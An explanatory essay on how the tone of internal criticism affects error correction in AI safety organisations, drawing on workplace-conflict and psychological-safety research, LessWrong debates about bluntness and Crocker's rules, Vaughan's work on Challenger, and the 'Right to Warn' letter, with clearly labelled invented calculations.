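# How the tone of internal criticism affects error correction in AI safety organisations

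## What tone is and where it can affect error correction

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The people who do it work in the companies that build the systems, outside testing groups, universities and small nonprofits. Much of their work involves judging other people's work, including whether a test measures the right thing, whether a safeguard holds and whether a model is fit to release. They make mistakes, and often only a colleague can notice them, because few outsiders see unfinished work.

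A missed mistake can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Suppose a company tests whether a new model will help people write malicious software, but the test is flawed. The model passes, managers rely on the result, and the company releases a model that helps criminals. Fixing the test might have taken two days, but undoing the release may be impossible, particularly if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone can then copy them.

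Error correction is the process of noticing, reporting, understanding, judging and fixing a mistake. The question is whether harsh or adversarial criticism makes people more or less likely to complete that process. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of tone inside an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from other workplaces and psychology laboratories.

### The components of tone

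Tone is how someone expresses a criticism, as distinct from its content. Management researchers have usually sorted workplace conflict by its subject: the task, the logistics or the personal relationship. Weingart, Behfar and colleagues (2015), in *The Directness and Oppositional Intensity of Conflict Expression*, proposed looking at how people express it. Directness is how explicitly a speaker conveys opposition. It depends partly on who is listening, so a scathing complaint to a colleague outside the dispute counts as indirect, however plain the language. Oppositional intensity is how forcefully the speaker conveys opposition. It shows in how entrenched they are, whether they try to undermine the other side, and how little room they leave for a reply.

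For error correction, a criticism should count as direct only if it states what is wrong and who should act. *What you say or how you say it* (D'Costa, Rowbotham and Hu, 2024) gives "I hate your idea and think you are stupid" as an example of a remark that is both very direct and very intense. It makes the opposition explicit, but nobody could use it to fix anything because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the idea.

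Hostility is contempt, insult or threat aimed at a person. *Managing Conflict with Collaborators*, a set of workshop slides by Weingart, classes personal insults as high intensity. It helps to separate hostility from intensity, because a researcher can flatly refuse to approve a test while thinking well of the colleague who wrote it.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer finds that 40 of the 200 questions in a safety test also appear in the model's training data, so a pass does not show how the model will handle new requests. The reviewer wants the test's author to rerun the test with new questions before Friday's release decision.

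| Tone | Wording |
|---|---|
| Indirect, low intensity | "I noticed that 40 of the 200 questions seem to be in the training data too. I'm probably missing something, but I do wonder how much the pass tells us about new requests, and whether fresh questions might be worth a thought before Friday." |
| Direct, low intensity | "Forty of the 200 questions are in the training data, so the pass doesn't tell us how the model treats new requests. Please rerun the test with fresh questions before Friday. If I have the overlap wrong, show me." |
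| Direct, high intensity, no hostility | "Forty of the 200 questions are in the training data, so the pass doesn't tell us how the model treats new requests. You have to rerun the test with fresh questions before Friday. I won't approve it otherwise, and I'm not going to debate this." |
| Direct and hostile | "Forty of the 200 questions are in the training data, so the pass doesn't tell us how the model treats new requests. A first-year student would have checked. Rerun it with fresh questions before Friday, if you can manage that." |
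| Indirect and hostile | "Congratulations on the pass. Amazing how well a model treats requests when 40 of the 200 are in its training data. Maybe someone will surprise us with fresh questions before Friday." |

All five versions contain the overlap, the doubt about the pass and the remedy. In the mild, indirect version, the author has to find the request among the hedges, and a busy author could reasonably conclude that nothing much is wrong. The forceful version without hostility is clear but leaves no room for a reply, which matters if the reviewer is mistaken. For example, the author may have included those 40 questions deliberately, to compare the model's behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar requests. The sarcastic version is both insulting and unclear, so insulting criticism is not necessarily frank.

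Weingart calls the direct, low-intensity combination "debate" and regards the alternatives (arguing, undermining and disguising) as harmful. *Conflict Expression Tendencies in Workgroups*, published in June 2026 by Yeonjeong Kim, Weingart and colleagues, presents a questionnaire that measures these habits in working groups. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Workplace Conflict Expression Shapes Team Performance* reports that across six laboratory and field studies, debating generally improved people's mood, their trust and the information they acquired, while the other habits had negative effects. Those outcomes are encouraging for error correction, though none of them directly measures how many mistakes were caught. The questionnaire also relies on members' perceptions, which can differ within a group even about the same exchange.

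This research does not support treating a soft tone as the safe default. Kristin Behfar, who co-wrote the 2015 framework, reports in Darden Ideas to Action's *Why Can't We Be Friends* that in American samples, mild, indirect conflict harmed outcomes as much as high-intensity fights did.

It is harder to say how much tone matters compared with content. D'Costa and colleagues compared the two in 12,630 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They tried to predict which discussions had ended in personal attacks and which in a changed mind. Predictions based on expression scored 0.88 on F1, a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1, and those based on content scored 0.81. Taking turns and contributing equally were among the best predictors. The gap between the scores is modest, and the forum's users were strangers who, unlike colleagues at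 an AI safety organisation, had no shared test to fix.

### Warnings and answers

When a junior researcher tells a department head that a test is flawed, organisational researchers call this voice. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone in a higher position. Withholding them is silence. Voice can also be directed to a colleague of equal rank who could act. The same person can speak up about one flaw and stay silent about another, so a manager who hears a lot from someone may not have heard everything. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes voice and silence as only weakly correlated.

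Warnings to superiors typically fail by being too soft. Deference turns them into hints or questions, a habit known as mitigated speech and familiar from airline cockpits. Junior researchers have some reason to hint. *Say what you need to say* sets out two rival arguments: a direct challenge may lose a manager's support by threatening their position, or win it by helping them understand the issue. One experiment and two field studies in *Say it as it is* (2018) suggest that the effect of directness depends on the speaker. In the American studies, managers endorsed direct suggestions more often when the speaker was credible; in the Chinese study, they did so when the speaker was polite. Directness and politeness can therefore work together. The American result is less encouraging for newcomers who have not yet built a reputation.

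The department head, in turn, answers the warning and at other times reviews the junior researcher's own work. Harshness is the more likely failure here, since the head risks little by it and the researcher may be worried about their job. Behfar explains in Darden Ideas to Action that when opposition is both direct and intense, and one person has more power, the exchange can end in withdrawal or submission. The head then hears no further objection and may mistake that for agreement.

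It is therefore consistent to tell the junior researcher to be blunter and the department head to be gentler. People who argue about tone can easily misunderstand each other when one is picturing a hint that nobody noticed and the other a boss who shouts. When peers review each other's code, both failures can occur in the same conversation.

### What tone could do at each step

Tone can affect error correction before anyone notices a mistake, because it can change how people check their work and when they share it. An author who expects a severe review may check the work more carefully, but may also hold back drafts until late, when fewer people can look at them and changes take more work. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, counts asking for help and seeking feedback among the ways teams learn, and points out that both can make a person look incompetent.

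Some groups try to get more objections by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whether or not they believe the objections. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view. A devil's advocate and an authentic dissenter can use the same words and tone, and any difference in their effect must then come from what listeners believe about the speaker.

Fear matters most at the reporting step. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up, asking questions or admitting a mistake will not bring punishment or humiliation. Edmondson, who has studied factory teams and the reporting of drug errors in hospitals, distinguishes it from cohesiveness, which can make people less willing to disagree, and from permissiveness or constant cheerfulness. A psychologically safe team can therefore be very blunt. Besides feeling safe, a potential reporter needs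 to believe that the team can do something useful with the information.

Reporting a flaw is harder than proposing an improvement. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of research on what happens after people speak up, distinguishes new ideas ("promotive" voice) from concerns about harmful practices ("prohibitive" voice). Listeners may miss the good intention behind a concern and become defensive. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice* (2022) found that people felt proud after offering ideas and anxious after raising concerns. A report that a safety test is broken is almost by definition prohibitive voice, so some of the discomfort comes from the content, and rewording the report won't remove it.

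How well the recipient understands a criticism depends mostly on how direct it is. Indirect criticism may attract little attention when it is mild. It attracts plenty when it is intense, but according to Behfar in Darden Ideas to Action, the recipient then focuses on working out the critic's intentions and saving face.

Then somebody has to judge whether the criticism is right and how much it matters. How forcefully someone objects can help with this. If a colleague who rarely objects refuses to approve a test, that is evidence of how serious they think the flaw is. It stops being evidence once everyone is forceful about everything. Force also changes how people respond. According to a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, people tend to meet low-intensity conflict with problem-solving, compromise or yielding, and high-intensity conflict by trying to impose their own position.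 Two people who are each trying to impose their position have probably stopped examining the 40 questions.

Tone has the least influence on fixing the error. The person fixing it needs time, authority and a willingness to move Friday's decision, and a well-worded criticism doesn't provide any of these. Pressure may speed up the repair, but it may also lead the author to do it grudgingly, replacing the 40 questions without checking the other 160.

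### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Every number in it is invented. Take teams whose members have noticed the same number of errors and who habitually use one tone both for warnings and for answers. Then:

errors caught = share reported × share understood × share acted on

"Acted on" covers both judging and fixing, and each share applies to whatever survived the step before.

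| Habitual tone | Reported | Understood | Acted on | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Direct and respectful | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 38% |
| Hostile | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% |

Of 100 errors noticed in the soft team, people mention 80, the right colleague understands 40, and the team fixes 24. People in the direct team mention fewer errors, because speaking plainly takes more courage, but their colleagues misunderstand far fewer of them. In the hostile team, people never mention most errors.

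Some plausible changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking. Weingart and colleagues argue that culture shapes how people perceive conflict. If the soft team's members are used to reading hints and understand more than about 79% of them, the soft team overtakes the direct one. It also overtakes the direct team if directness frightens people enough to push that team's reporting below about 44%.

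If the hostile team reports 40% of errors and understands 90% of those reports, it can catch at most 36% of errors, even if it acts on every report it understands. It beats the soft team if it acts on more than two thirds of the reports it understands, but to beat the direct team it needs more reports, or near-perfect understanding and action together. If hostility did not reduce reporting from 70%, and the pressure raised action to 80%, the hostile team would catch 50% of errors and come out well ahead. Much of the dispute about harshness is therefore about whether it reduces reporting, and by how much.

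A team can also do worse than any row in the table. If seniors are hostile and juniors respond by hinting, the shares might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the team would catch 10% of errors.

### Later reports and false alarms

The table describes a single moment, but people remember how their last warning went. Danielle King, a psychologist at Rice University, argues in Canadian HR Reporter's *Bosses’ reaction influences whether workers speak up* that managers who want help detecting errors have to be careful how they say no. Nieberle and Fladerer describe how a speaker can lose status among co-workers when a manager who feels threatened rejects their suggestion. The rejection has a chilling effect if those co-workers learn from this to keep their own concerns to themselves.

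Suppose a team that gives hostile answers starts with 70% of errors reported, 90% of those understood and 80% of those acted on. It catches about 50% of its errors in the first month. If the share reported then shrinks by a fifth every month, the team drops below the direct team's 38% in the third month, and by the end of the fourth it has caught fewer errors in total than the direct team. A manager who judged the policy after one month would have called it a success, and might later mistake the fall in reports for a fall in errors.

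People also stay quiet because they think speaking up is pointless, and *The Bridge*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), cites evidence that this may be more common than staying quiet out of fear. A department head who warmly thanks everyone who reports a problem but changes nothing could end up with as little information as one who shouts.

More reports also mean more mistaken ones, which take time to check. Edmondson acknowledges that learning behaviour takes time with no assurance of results, and may not be worthwhile in highly routine work. Suppose, using invented figures, that for every 100 errors noticed, the direct team spends two days on each of 60 false alarms, while the hostile team, where people speak only when they are certain, spends two days on each of 10. The direct team spends 100 extra working days for about 20 extra fixes, or five days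 per fix. That is too long for a typing error in an internal memo, but well worth it for an error in a test that decides whether a model is released. Harsh answers are also a poor way to save this time, because people who suspect a flaw seldom know beforehand whether they are right. A researcher who is harshly reprimanded for a false alarm learns to keep later suspicions private, including correct ones.

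## Three views on how harsh internal criticism should be

Some people think a critic should say what is wrong without trying to make it pleasant. Others think criticism has to be bearable to give and to receive, because otherwise people hide their mistakes and eventually leave. Still others think tone is a side issue, and that whether a warning is heeded depends on who has power, what they gain by ignoring it and whether anyone has to act on it. These views overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement is factual.

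### Criticism should not be softened

The case against softening has its most determined defenders on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where many AI safety researchers post. Zack M. Davis (2023), in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, makes a deliberately limited claim: tactlessness helps people find out what is true, even if it is "probably not great" for ordinary life. The argument goes roughly like this:

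1. Politeness is largely a matter of concealing information that someone would prefer to keep hidden. This is why people distinguish an honest opinion from "just being polite".
2. Perfectly rational and honest reasoners would have no use for such concealment, because the value of information to them is never negative.
3. So people who try to reason that way will sometimes be ruder than convention allows.

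The claim about information is a standard result in decision theory:

value of a criticism = expected payoff if you hear it and then choose − expected payoff if you choose without hearing it

The value of the information in a criticism can't be negative, because a listener can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers at an AI company think there is a 20% chance that a safety test is flawed. Releasing the model is worth 10 to them if the test is sound and −30 if it is flawed, while delaying is worth 0. Without more information, they release, with an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If a reviewer can tell them for certain whether the test is flawed, they release only when it is sound, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The reviewer's information is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

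The theorem, however, covers the content of a criticism, not its delivery, so it gives a good reason to want criticism but a much weaker one to be rude. If the reviewer is so rude that the managers have only an even chance of taking in the criticism, it is worth 3. If they then stop inviting the reviewer to meetings, they may lose more than 6 over the following year. Davis accepts that real people experience bad news as a bad event, even when it only describes what was already true.

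A reviewer who commented under Davis's post disputes the last step of the argument. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need to stop and think, but a person imitating one does, so copying the ideal reasoner's manners won't necessarily make that person more accurate. The reviewer also quotes a weaker claim by Davis, that people who want accurate shared beliefs will "end up being socially ungraceful sometimes". This claim is hard to deny, but we can't tell from it how often that would happen.

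Davis's real-life example is a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Even the senior physicists there revered Niels Bohr. Before Bohr's second meeting with them, his son telephoned the young Feynman and asked him to talk with Bohr privately. For about two hours Bohr proposed ideas and Feynman said which ones wouldn't work. The son later explained that Feynman was the only person there who wasn't afraid to tell Bohr when an idea was crazy.

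The story of Feynman and Bohr is a good illustration of why senior people should want blunt juniors. It is a weaker defence of harshness in general, because Bohr had asked for blunt criticism, Feynman attacked the ideas rather than Bohr himself, and Feynman was the junior of the two. If Bohr had said the same things to a nervous new arrival, he might have learned nothing.

#### Crocker's rules

People can ask for this treatment in advance by adopting Crocker's rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker, an early contributor to Wikipedia. A listener who adopts them gives other people permission to ignore the listener's feelings and concentrate on conveying information. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Crocker's Rules*, the listener also accepts full responsibility for taking offence. The usual wording, which HorlogeSkynet reposted on GitHub, is that anyone may "call you a moron and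 claim to be doing you a favor". Two people who both adopt the rules should be able to exchange everything relevant in the least possible time.

Supporters value the rules for their speed, and also because rudeness can be informative, since it helps to know that a colleague is losing patience. But the waiver covers only the person who makes it. An earlier version of *Crocker's Rules* encourages tact towards anyone who hasn't accepted them.

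This restriction causes problems in an organisation. Department heads can waive politeness for themselves but not for their team, and a junior researcher whom the head invites to do the same may not feel free to refuse. Onlookers haven't waived it either. Three new colleagues who watch an author happily accept a savage review may still keep their own drafts to themselves.

Even willing listeners differ in how blunt they need criticism to be, so no single level would suit everyone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Crocker's Rules: How far to take it?* illustrates this with a numerical scale of politeness. If a speaker's politeness is 10, a listener whose normal level is 0 may find the disapproval so polite that they miss it. A listener used to 8 understands it perfectly, while one used to 17 finds it so rude that they stop taking it in.

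#### The cost of tact

Opponents of softening criticism also say that tact uses up attention. Davis thinks that fussing over who one is talking to, or how certain one sounds, distracts from "worrying about the physics".

Screwtape (2025), in *Lack of social grace is a lack of skill*, replies that most of the effort of being gracious goes into learning how. Chinese takes years to learn, but a fluent speaker can say a sentence in it as easily as in English. Likewise, "There's a car coming" is no harder to say than "Hey moron, there's a car coming." Screwtape admits that there are real trade-offs in some cases, and doesn't want LessWrong to sacrifice any honesty for grace, but thinks people could often be more gracious without giving anything up.

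One commenter answered that the best warning is to shout "CAR", and described an agreement between spouses that the passenger may shout about danger and the driver won't take it personally. This is a sort of Crocker's rule for emergencies. It seems a better model for a safety team than a general licence to be rude, because both people agreed to it beforehand and it applies only when seconds matter.

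Another commenter worried that practising tact could make people reluctant to risk goodwill by being honest, because they get a small reward each time they please a listener and may come to value those rewards. This is a more serious problem than the time lost to rewording, particularly in an organisation that promotes people for being easy to work with.

#### Politeness as a way out

The remaining argument is that a demand for politeness lets people dismiss a criticism for its manner without finding out whether it is right. Davis (2026), in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, defends a persistent LessWrong critic whom the site's moderators had banned for three years. Davis notes that a typical complaint about the forum, that commenters tear apart minor points and act superior, includes no claim that the commenters are wrong.

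Davis also describes emailing Achmiz for help revising the conclusion of a published post after commenters misread it. Achmiz rejected one explanation after another until Davis cut a favourite analogy. Davis thinks most friends would have noticed the fondness for it and given in, and the post would have been worse. One might reply that Davis's gratitude is understandable, but that Achmiz helped by being persistent, which a courteous person can also be.

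Achmiz has also argued that an author who ignores a simple request for a definition or example "should be interpreted as ignorant". Davis defends this as a probabilistic inference, since people who can't answer are more likely to stay silent than people who can. However, the inference weakens as the critic gets harsher. Suppose 90% of authors who have no answer ignore a civil question, and so do 30% of those who have one. Authors with no answer are then three times as likely to stay silent. If the questioner is so unpleasant that the figures rise to 95% and 80%, they are only about 1.2 times as likely to, and the critic learns almost nothing from silence.

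The best objection to this position comes from Oliver Habryka, the forum's head moderator. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he estimates that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. The critic can leave at any point, while the author feels obliged to respond, so a few critics can wear out almost any author, however good the work is. Habryka also objects to sneering in which the critic never says what the problem is, but this is a complaint about too little directness and would not apply to Feynman.

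Davis replies that an honest author benefits whenever a critic finds a real flaw, and that readers can ignore or vote down criticism that finds none. Achmiz has said the same about all comments, including Achmiz's own. Habryka doubts that authors can ignore such comments without social consequences.

Whether the five-to-one ratio matters depends on the stakes. A question that takes ten minutes to write and fifty to answer takes up an hour of staff time. If finding a flaw saves 40 hours of later work, the question is worth asking whenever it has more than a one in 40 chance of finding one. The saving could be much larger for a test that decides whether a company releases a model. But Davis's remedy for bad questions is to ignore them, and employees can't do that when they need the reviewer's approval, which is also when good questions are most valuable.

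### People have to be able to bear it

A critic can only find errors in work that people are willing to show. Those who favour bearable criticism argue that people who expect harsh treatment show less work, show it later and admit fewer doubts, until the critic has little left to correct.

Lizka Vaintrob came to this view after starting with a "very pro-criticism attitude" and thinking it virtuous to engage with all criticism, according to an October 2024 note in *Lizka's Quick takes*. Vaintrob worked on the online forum of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has close ties to AI safety, and helped run a contest for criticism of the movement. Vaintrob still thinks that people supply too little criticism, often because they fear the consequences, and that they easily dismiss true and important criticism without noticing.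 But Vaintrob also thinks that getting anything done is hard, that people who do it get too little appreciation, and that anyone who takes a leading or public role attracts a lot of stressful criticism, which leads some people to avoid such roles. In Vaintrob's view, answering critics also takes time, and not every criticism deserves that time.

These harms are easier to miss than the benefit of finding a flaw. Nobody records the project that a researcher quietly dropped after a bad review, or the useful work they would have done in the week they spent defending themselves.

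A companion note by Vaintrob explains why harsh criticism might hinder the correction of the most important errors. Vaintrob distinguishes sudden blunders from "slow-rolling mistakes", such as working on the wrong thing for months. Vaintrob once sent out a newsletter with the wrong issue number, which felt dreadful but hardly mattered. The slow mistakes mattered much more, and Vaintrob noticed them through a nagging worry, feedback, or several conversations with someone who disagreed. Support and reassurance from colleagues helped Vaintrob see this difference.

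If that is typical, a harsh critic could be good at correcting wrong numbers but bad at correcting wrong plans. One contemptuous message is enough to get a number changed, but changing someone's mind about a year's work usually takes several conversations, and the person has to come back for them.

Amy Edmondson, whose research on psychological safety appeared in the previous section, has argued for years that it doesn't require people to be nice. *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal “Anything Goes”* rejects the idea that it means lower standards or less accountability. Edmondson wants a workplace where people aren't afraid of difficult conversations and have them respectfully with both their superiors and their subordinates. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2025) says that "Nice is the easy way out of a difficult conversation" and treats honesty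 as part of kindness. A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health adds that leaders don't have to agree with every idea, and that psychological safety doesn't protect anyone from being laid off.

According to Psych Safety's summary of the same article, Edmondson and Kerrissey illustrate the point with President Kennedy. In 1961 his advisers kept their doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion to themselves. Kennedy then set up a process that forced people to be candid, and used it in the Cuban missile crisis the following year. Two crises can't establish much, and Kennedy changed the procedure as well as the mood, so people who care mainly about structure can also cite the example. The summary also notes that Edmondson and Kerrissey both disclosed paid consulting for Google, and Edmondson for Microsoft, which the article discusses. These ties are relevant to the question of how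 AI companies should treat their critics.

Requiring criticism to be bearable could let the people criticised decide how much of it they will accept. Habryka does not favour sneering, but describes professional groups whose members protect one another's reputations. In one illustration, doctors at a hospital jointly refuse to take part in a randomised trial of which of them are most effective, because measuring performance would hurt their unity. Their patients would be worse off, even though the doctors would feel comfortable with each other.

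Edmondson can answer that those doctors are nice to each other but lack psychological safety, because none of them could safely propose the trial. This is a fair use of the definition, but if researchers conclude that every pleasant team that hides its errors must lack psychological safety, no evidence could count against the theory. They can avoid this only by measuring psychological safety separately from the errors they hope to explain.

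The theory is also hard to turn into advice. A psychologically safe team can still be very blunt, so a reviewer who knows that a team needs safety still can't tell whether "this test is worthless" goes too far. Vaintrob acknowledges this and offers only a tentative recommendation that the average critic in the movement should work a bit harder to make criticism productive.

### Tone matters less than power and incentives

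People who put power and incentives first worry most about the case where the reviewer from the previous section finds the 40 test questions in the training data and explains the problem perfectly, but the company still releases the model on Friday.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan did much of the research behind this view. Psych Safety's *The Dark Side of Organizations* summarises her general argument that failure is a normal by-product of organisations, because the arrangements that make them effective also generate errors. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". In *Theorizing disaster*, she describes arriving at a revisionist explanation of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which treats the launch decision as a mistake rather than misconduct.

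Three of Vaughan's ideas carry over readily to a safety test:

- **Normalisation of deviance.** Over time, people redefine an anomaly as normal, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains. A team might find five leaked questions in one test and release the model without incident, then accept fifteen in the next. By the time there are 40, leaks are something the team has experience with.
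- **Structural secrecy.** The division of labour keeps anyone from seeing the whole picture. Perhaps one team knows what is in the training data and another wrote the test, and neither has a reason to compare them.
- **Culture of production.** In Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, this is the background of schedule pressure and scarce resources that makes trading safety against deadlines seem routine. Here it is the assumption that Friday's date is fixed.

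Rewording criticism helps little with any of these. People can't be blunt about a problem if nobody knows it exists. Vaughan also describes cases where people did speak up. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan recounts that before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, worried engineers asked for satellite images of possible damage, and managers refused.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made a related argument about their industry in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argue that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and they don't believe that special corporate structures are enough to change this. They say the companies know a great deal about the risks and limits of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak duties to share it. In the signatories'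 view, without government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring those concerns. The signatories add that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks aren't yet regulated.

The signatories therefore ask companies for four commitments:

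1. not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits;
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, including public criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

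Six of the thirteen signed the letter anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter does not discuss rude colleagues, and politer code reviews would not have made it safer for those four to sign their names.

Still, the four commitments mostly protect the person who gives the warning and don't oblige anyone to act on it. William Saunders, one of the signatories, went further in testimony to the US Senate that September. Saunders (2024) said he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would, by themselves, make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do). He supported an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency.

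Tone and power are probably hard to separate, though. A reporting channel works only if people use it, and they won't if the person at the other end treats them with contempt. Normalisation of deviance also happens partly in conversation, as when somebody says that fifteen leaked questions are probably fine and nobody says plainly that last month's limit was five. The signatories seem to recognise this, since they ask for an open culture as well as legal protections.

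A defender of the structural view can accept all of that and still argue that the outcome depends on incentives. If a manager's bonus depends on Friday's release, a friendly conversation about the leaked questions will probably still end in a decision to release. A reviewer might answer that tone still matters in practice, because rewriting a comment takes five minutes and changing how a company pays its managers takes much longer. Even so, better wording could leave the main cause of a bad release untouched.

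### What the three sides share

Most defenders of bluntness don't defend insult. Davis discusses a comic film, set in a world without lies, in which a woman describes her date as fat and badly paid while he listens. Davis says that anyone who did this in our world could only be acting out of deliberate cruelty. Achmiz, in remarks that Davis quotes, denied posting "vulgarity, or personal insults". His critics heard contempt anyway, which shows that people who agree hostility is bad may still agree little about whether a particular comment is hostile. Crocker's rules permit insults, but only to people who have volunteered to be spoken to that way.

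The people who want criticism to be bearable don't want less of it. Edmondson and Kerrissey treat niceness as an evasion, and Vaintrob warns that requiring critics to phrase their points in particular ways will probably stifle some valuable ones. Habryka wants bad ideas to get torn apart. The letter's signatories want employees to be able to criticise their companies in public. Hardly anyone argues for vague hints or for abuse. The disagreement is about direct criticism of high oppositional intensity, and about how much hostility to tolerate from a critic who is often right.

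### The questions that divide them

The table gives the answers that each position seems to need. Few of its supporters have stated them this baldly.

| Question | Don't soften | Make it bearable | Power and incentives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harshness silence people? | Not many who have something useful to say | Yes, including onlookers | Less than contracts and retaliation do |
| Does it impair those who receive it? | Not enough to outweigh the clearer message | Yes, because they defend themselves instead of thinking | Perhaps, but understanding isn't the main obstacle |
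| Can appointed critics replace spontaneous ones? | Only if they persist as a real critic would | Possibly, if the role makes objecting safe | Only if they can stop a decision |
| Did ignored warnings fail because of their wording? | Often, because they were too soft | Often, because fear turned them into hints | Seldom, because nobody had to act on them |

**Does harshness silence people?** Harsh criticism impedes error correction if it leads people who know about a flaw to keep it to themselves. In an exchange Davis quotes, Achmiz doubted that a merely unpleasant commenter would drive away authors capable of useful contributions. If that is right, harshness mainly filters out weak work. Otherwise, an organisation that tolerates it also loses good researchers, one of whom may be the only person who has looked at the training data.

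**Does harsh criticism impair the people who receive it?** This is a separate question because people can stay in a discussion and still think badly. A commenter under Davis's post argues that irritated listeners turn against whatever belief the critic is pressing on them. For Davis's supporters to be right, harshness must at least sometimes make listeners more receptive, by making the message more memorable or more urgent. An experiment could test this by giving people the same correction in different tones and seeing who fixes the mistake.

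**Can appointed critics replace spontaneous ones?** If a company could get good objections by assigning someone to make them, it would depend less on anyone's courage, and the dispute about tone would matter much less. But Achmiz was useful to Davis because Achmiz really didn't understand the passage and wouldn't pretend to. A devil's advocate who isn't confused may stop objecting when the meeting ends.

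Whether a warning was ignored because of its wording depends on what the recipient understood. If a manager didn't understand a warning that a test was unsound, clearer wording might have helped. If the manager understood the warning but honestly disagreed, the critic needed better evidence or someone with better judgment to decide. If the manager believed the warning and released the model anyway, the wording was not the problem.

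## Whether harsh treatment stops people from reporting errors

Much of the case against harsh criticism rests on the claim that it makes people keep quiet about errors. In an early study of this question, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) predicted that hospital units with better leaders and better working relationships would have fewer drug errors, but those units had higher recorded error rates.

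### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson also sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

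Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect positive one). Recorded errors also correlated with the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74) and with how well members thought the unit performed (0.76).

Taken literally, this would mean that good managers cause drug errors. Edmondson thought it more likely that their staff were readier to report them:

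recorded errors = actual errors × share that come to light

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harsh unit makes 20 errors and records 20% of them, while a friendly unit makes 10 and records 80%. The harsh unit then has 4 errors on record and the friendly unit has 8, so the friendly unit looks twice as dangerous even though it made half as many errors.

The best support for this reading comes from how the errors were discovered. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because somebody had volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the charts. Unpreventable bad reactions to drugs showed no relation to leadership. This counts somewhat against the idea that the well-led units simply had sicker patients on more drugs, since those patients should also have had more of these reactions.

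A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

The nurses' comments suggest that treatment by the manager was part of the explanation. Harvard Magazine quotes one from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson quotes another saying that people there "get put on trial" over mistakes. A nurse in a more open unit said the drugs were so toxic that you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. That nurse took errors at least as seriously as the other two did, and saw their seriousness as a reason to report them.

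The study covered only eight units, however. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.74 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95, and chance could easily produce the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also accepts that the study can't separate actual errors from detected ones, so the open units may have made more mistakes, fewer or the same number. Being "put on trial" could refer to a manager's tone, to formal discipline or to both.

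An AI company could audit its own work afterwards to estimate what share of errors its staff reported. Suppose staff report 30 errors in a batch of safety tests, and auditors who haven't seen the reports find 20, of which 12 are among the 30. Staff reported 12 of the auditors' 20, or 60%, which suggests about 50 errors in total (30 ÷ 0.6). This method overstates the share reported if both groups tend to find the same easy errors, and it can't distinguish errors that somebody hid from errors that nobody on the team noticed. Comparing harsh and gentle teams this way would still be much better than counting their reports.

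### Factory teams

Edmondson's 1999 study was larger and examined how psychological safety might improve a team's work. She surveyed teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees and received responses from 427 members of 51 teams, including production, sales, management and product development teams. She also surveyed 150 managers from outside the teams who received their work, and 135 replied.

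Members rated seven statements about psychological safety on a seven-point scale. One was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Others were about taking risks, asking for help and bringing up problems. None was about how people express criticism, so a team could score well under a leader who is scathing about bad work but never holds it against anyone. It could also score badly under a courteous leader who counts past mistakes against people when deciding promotions.

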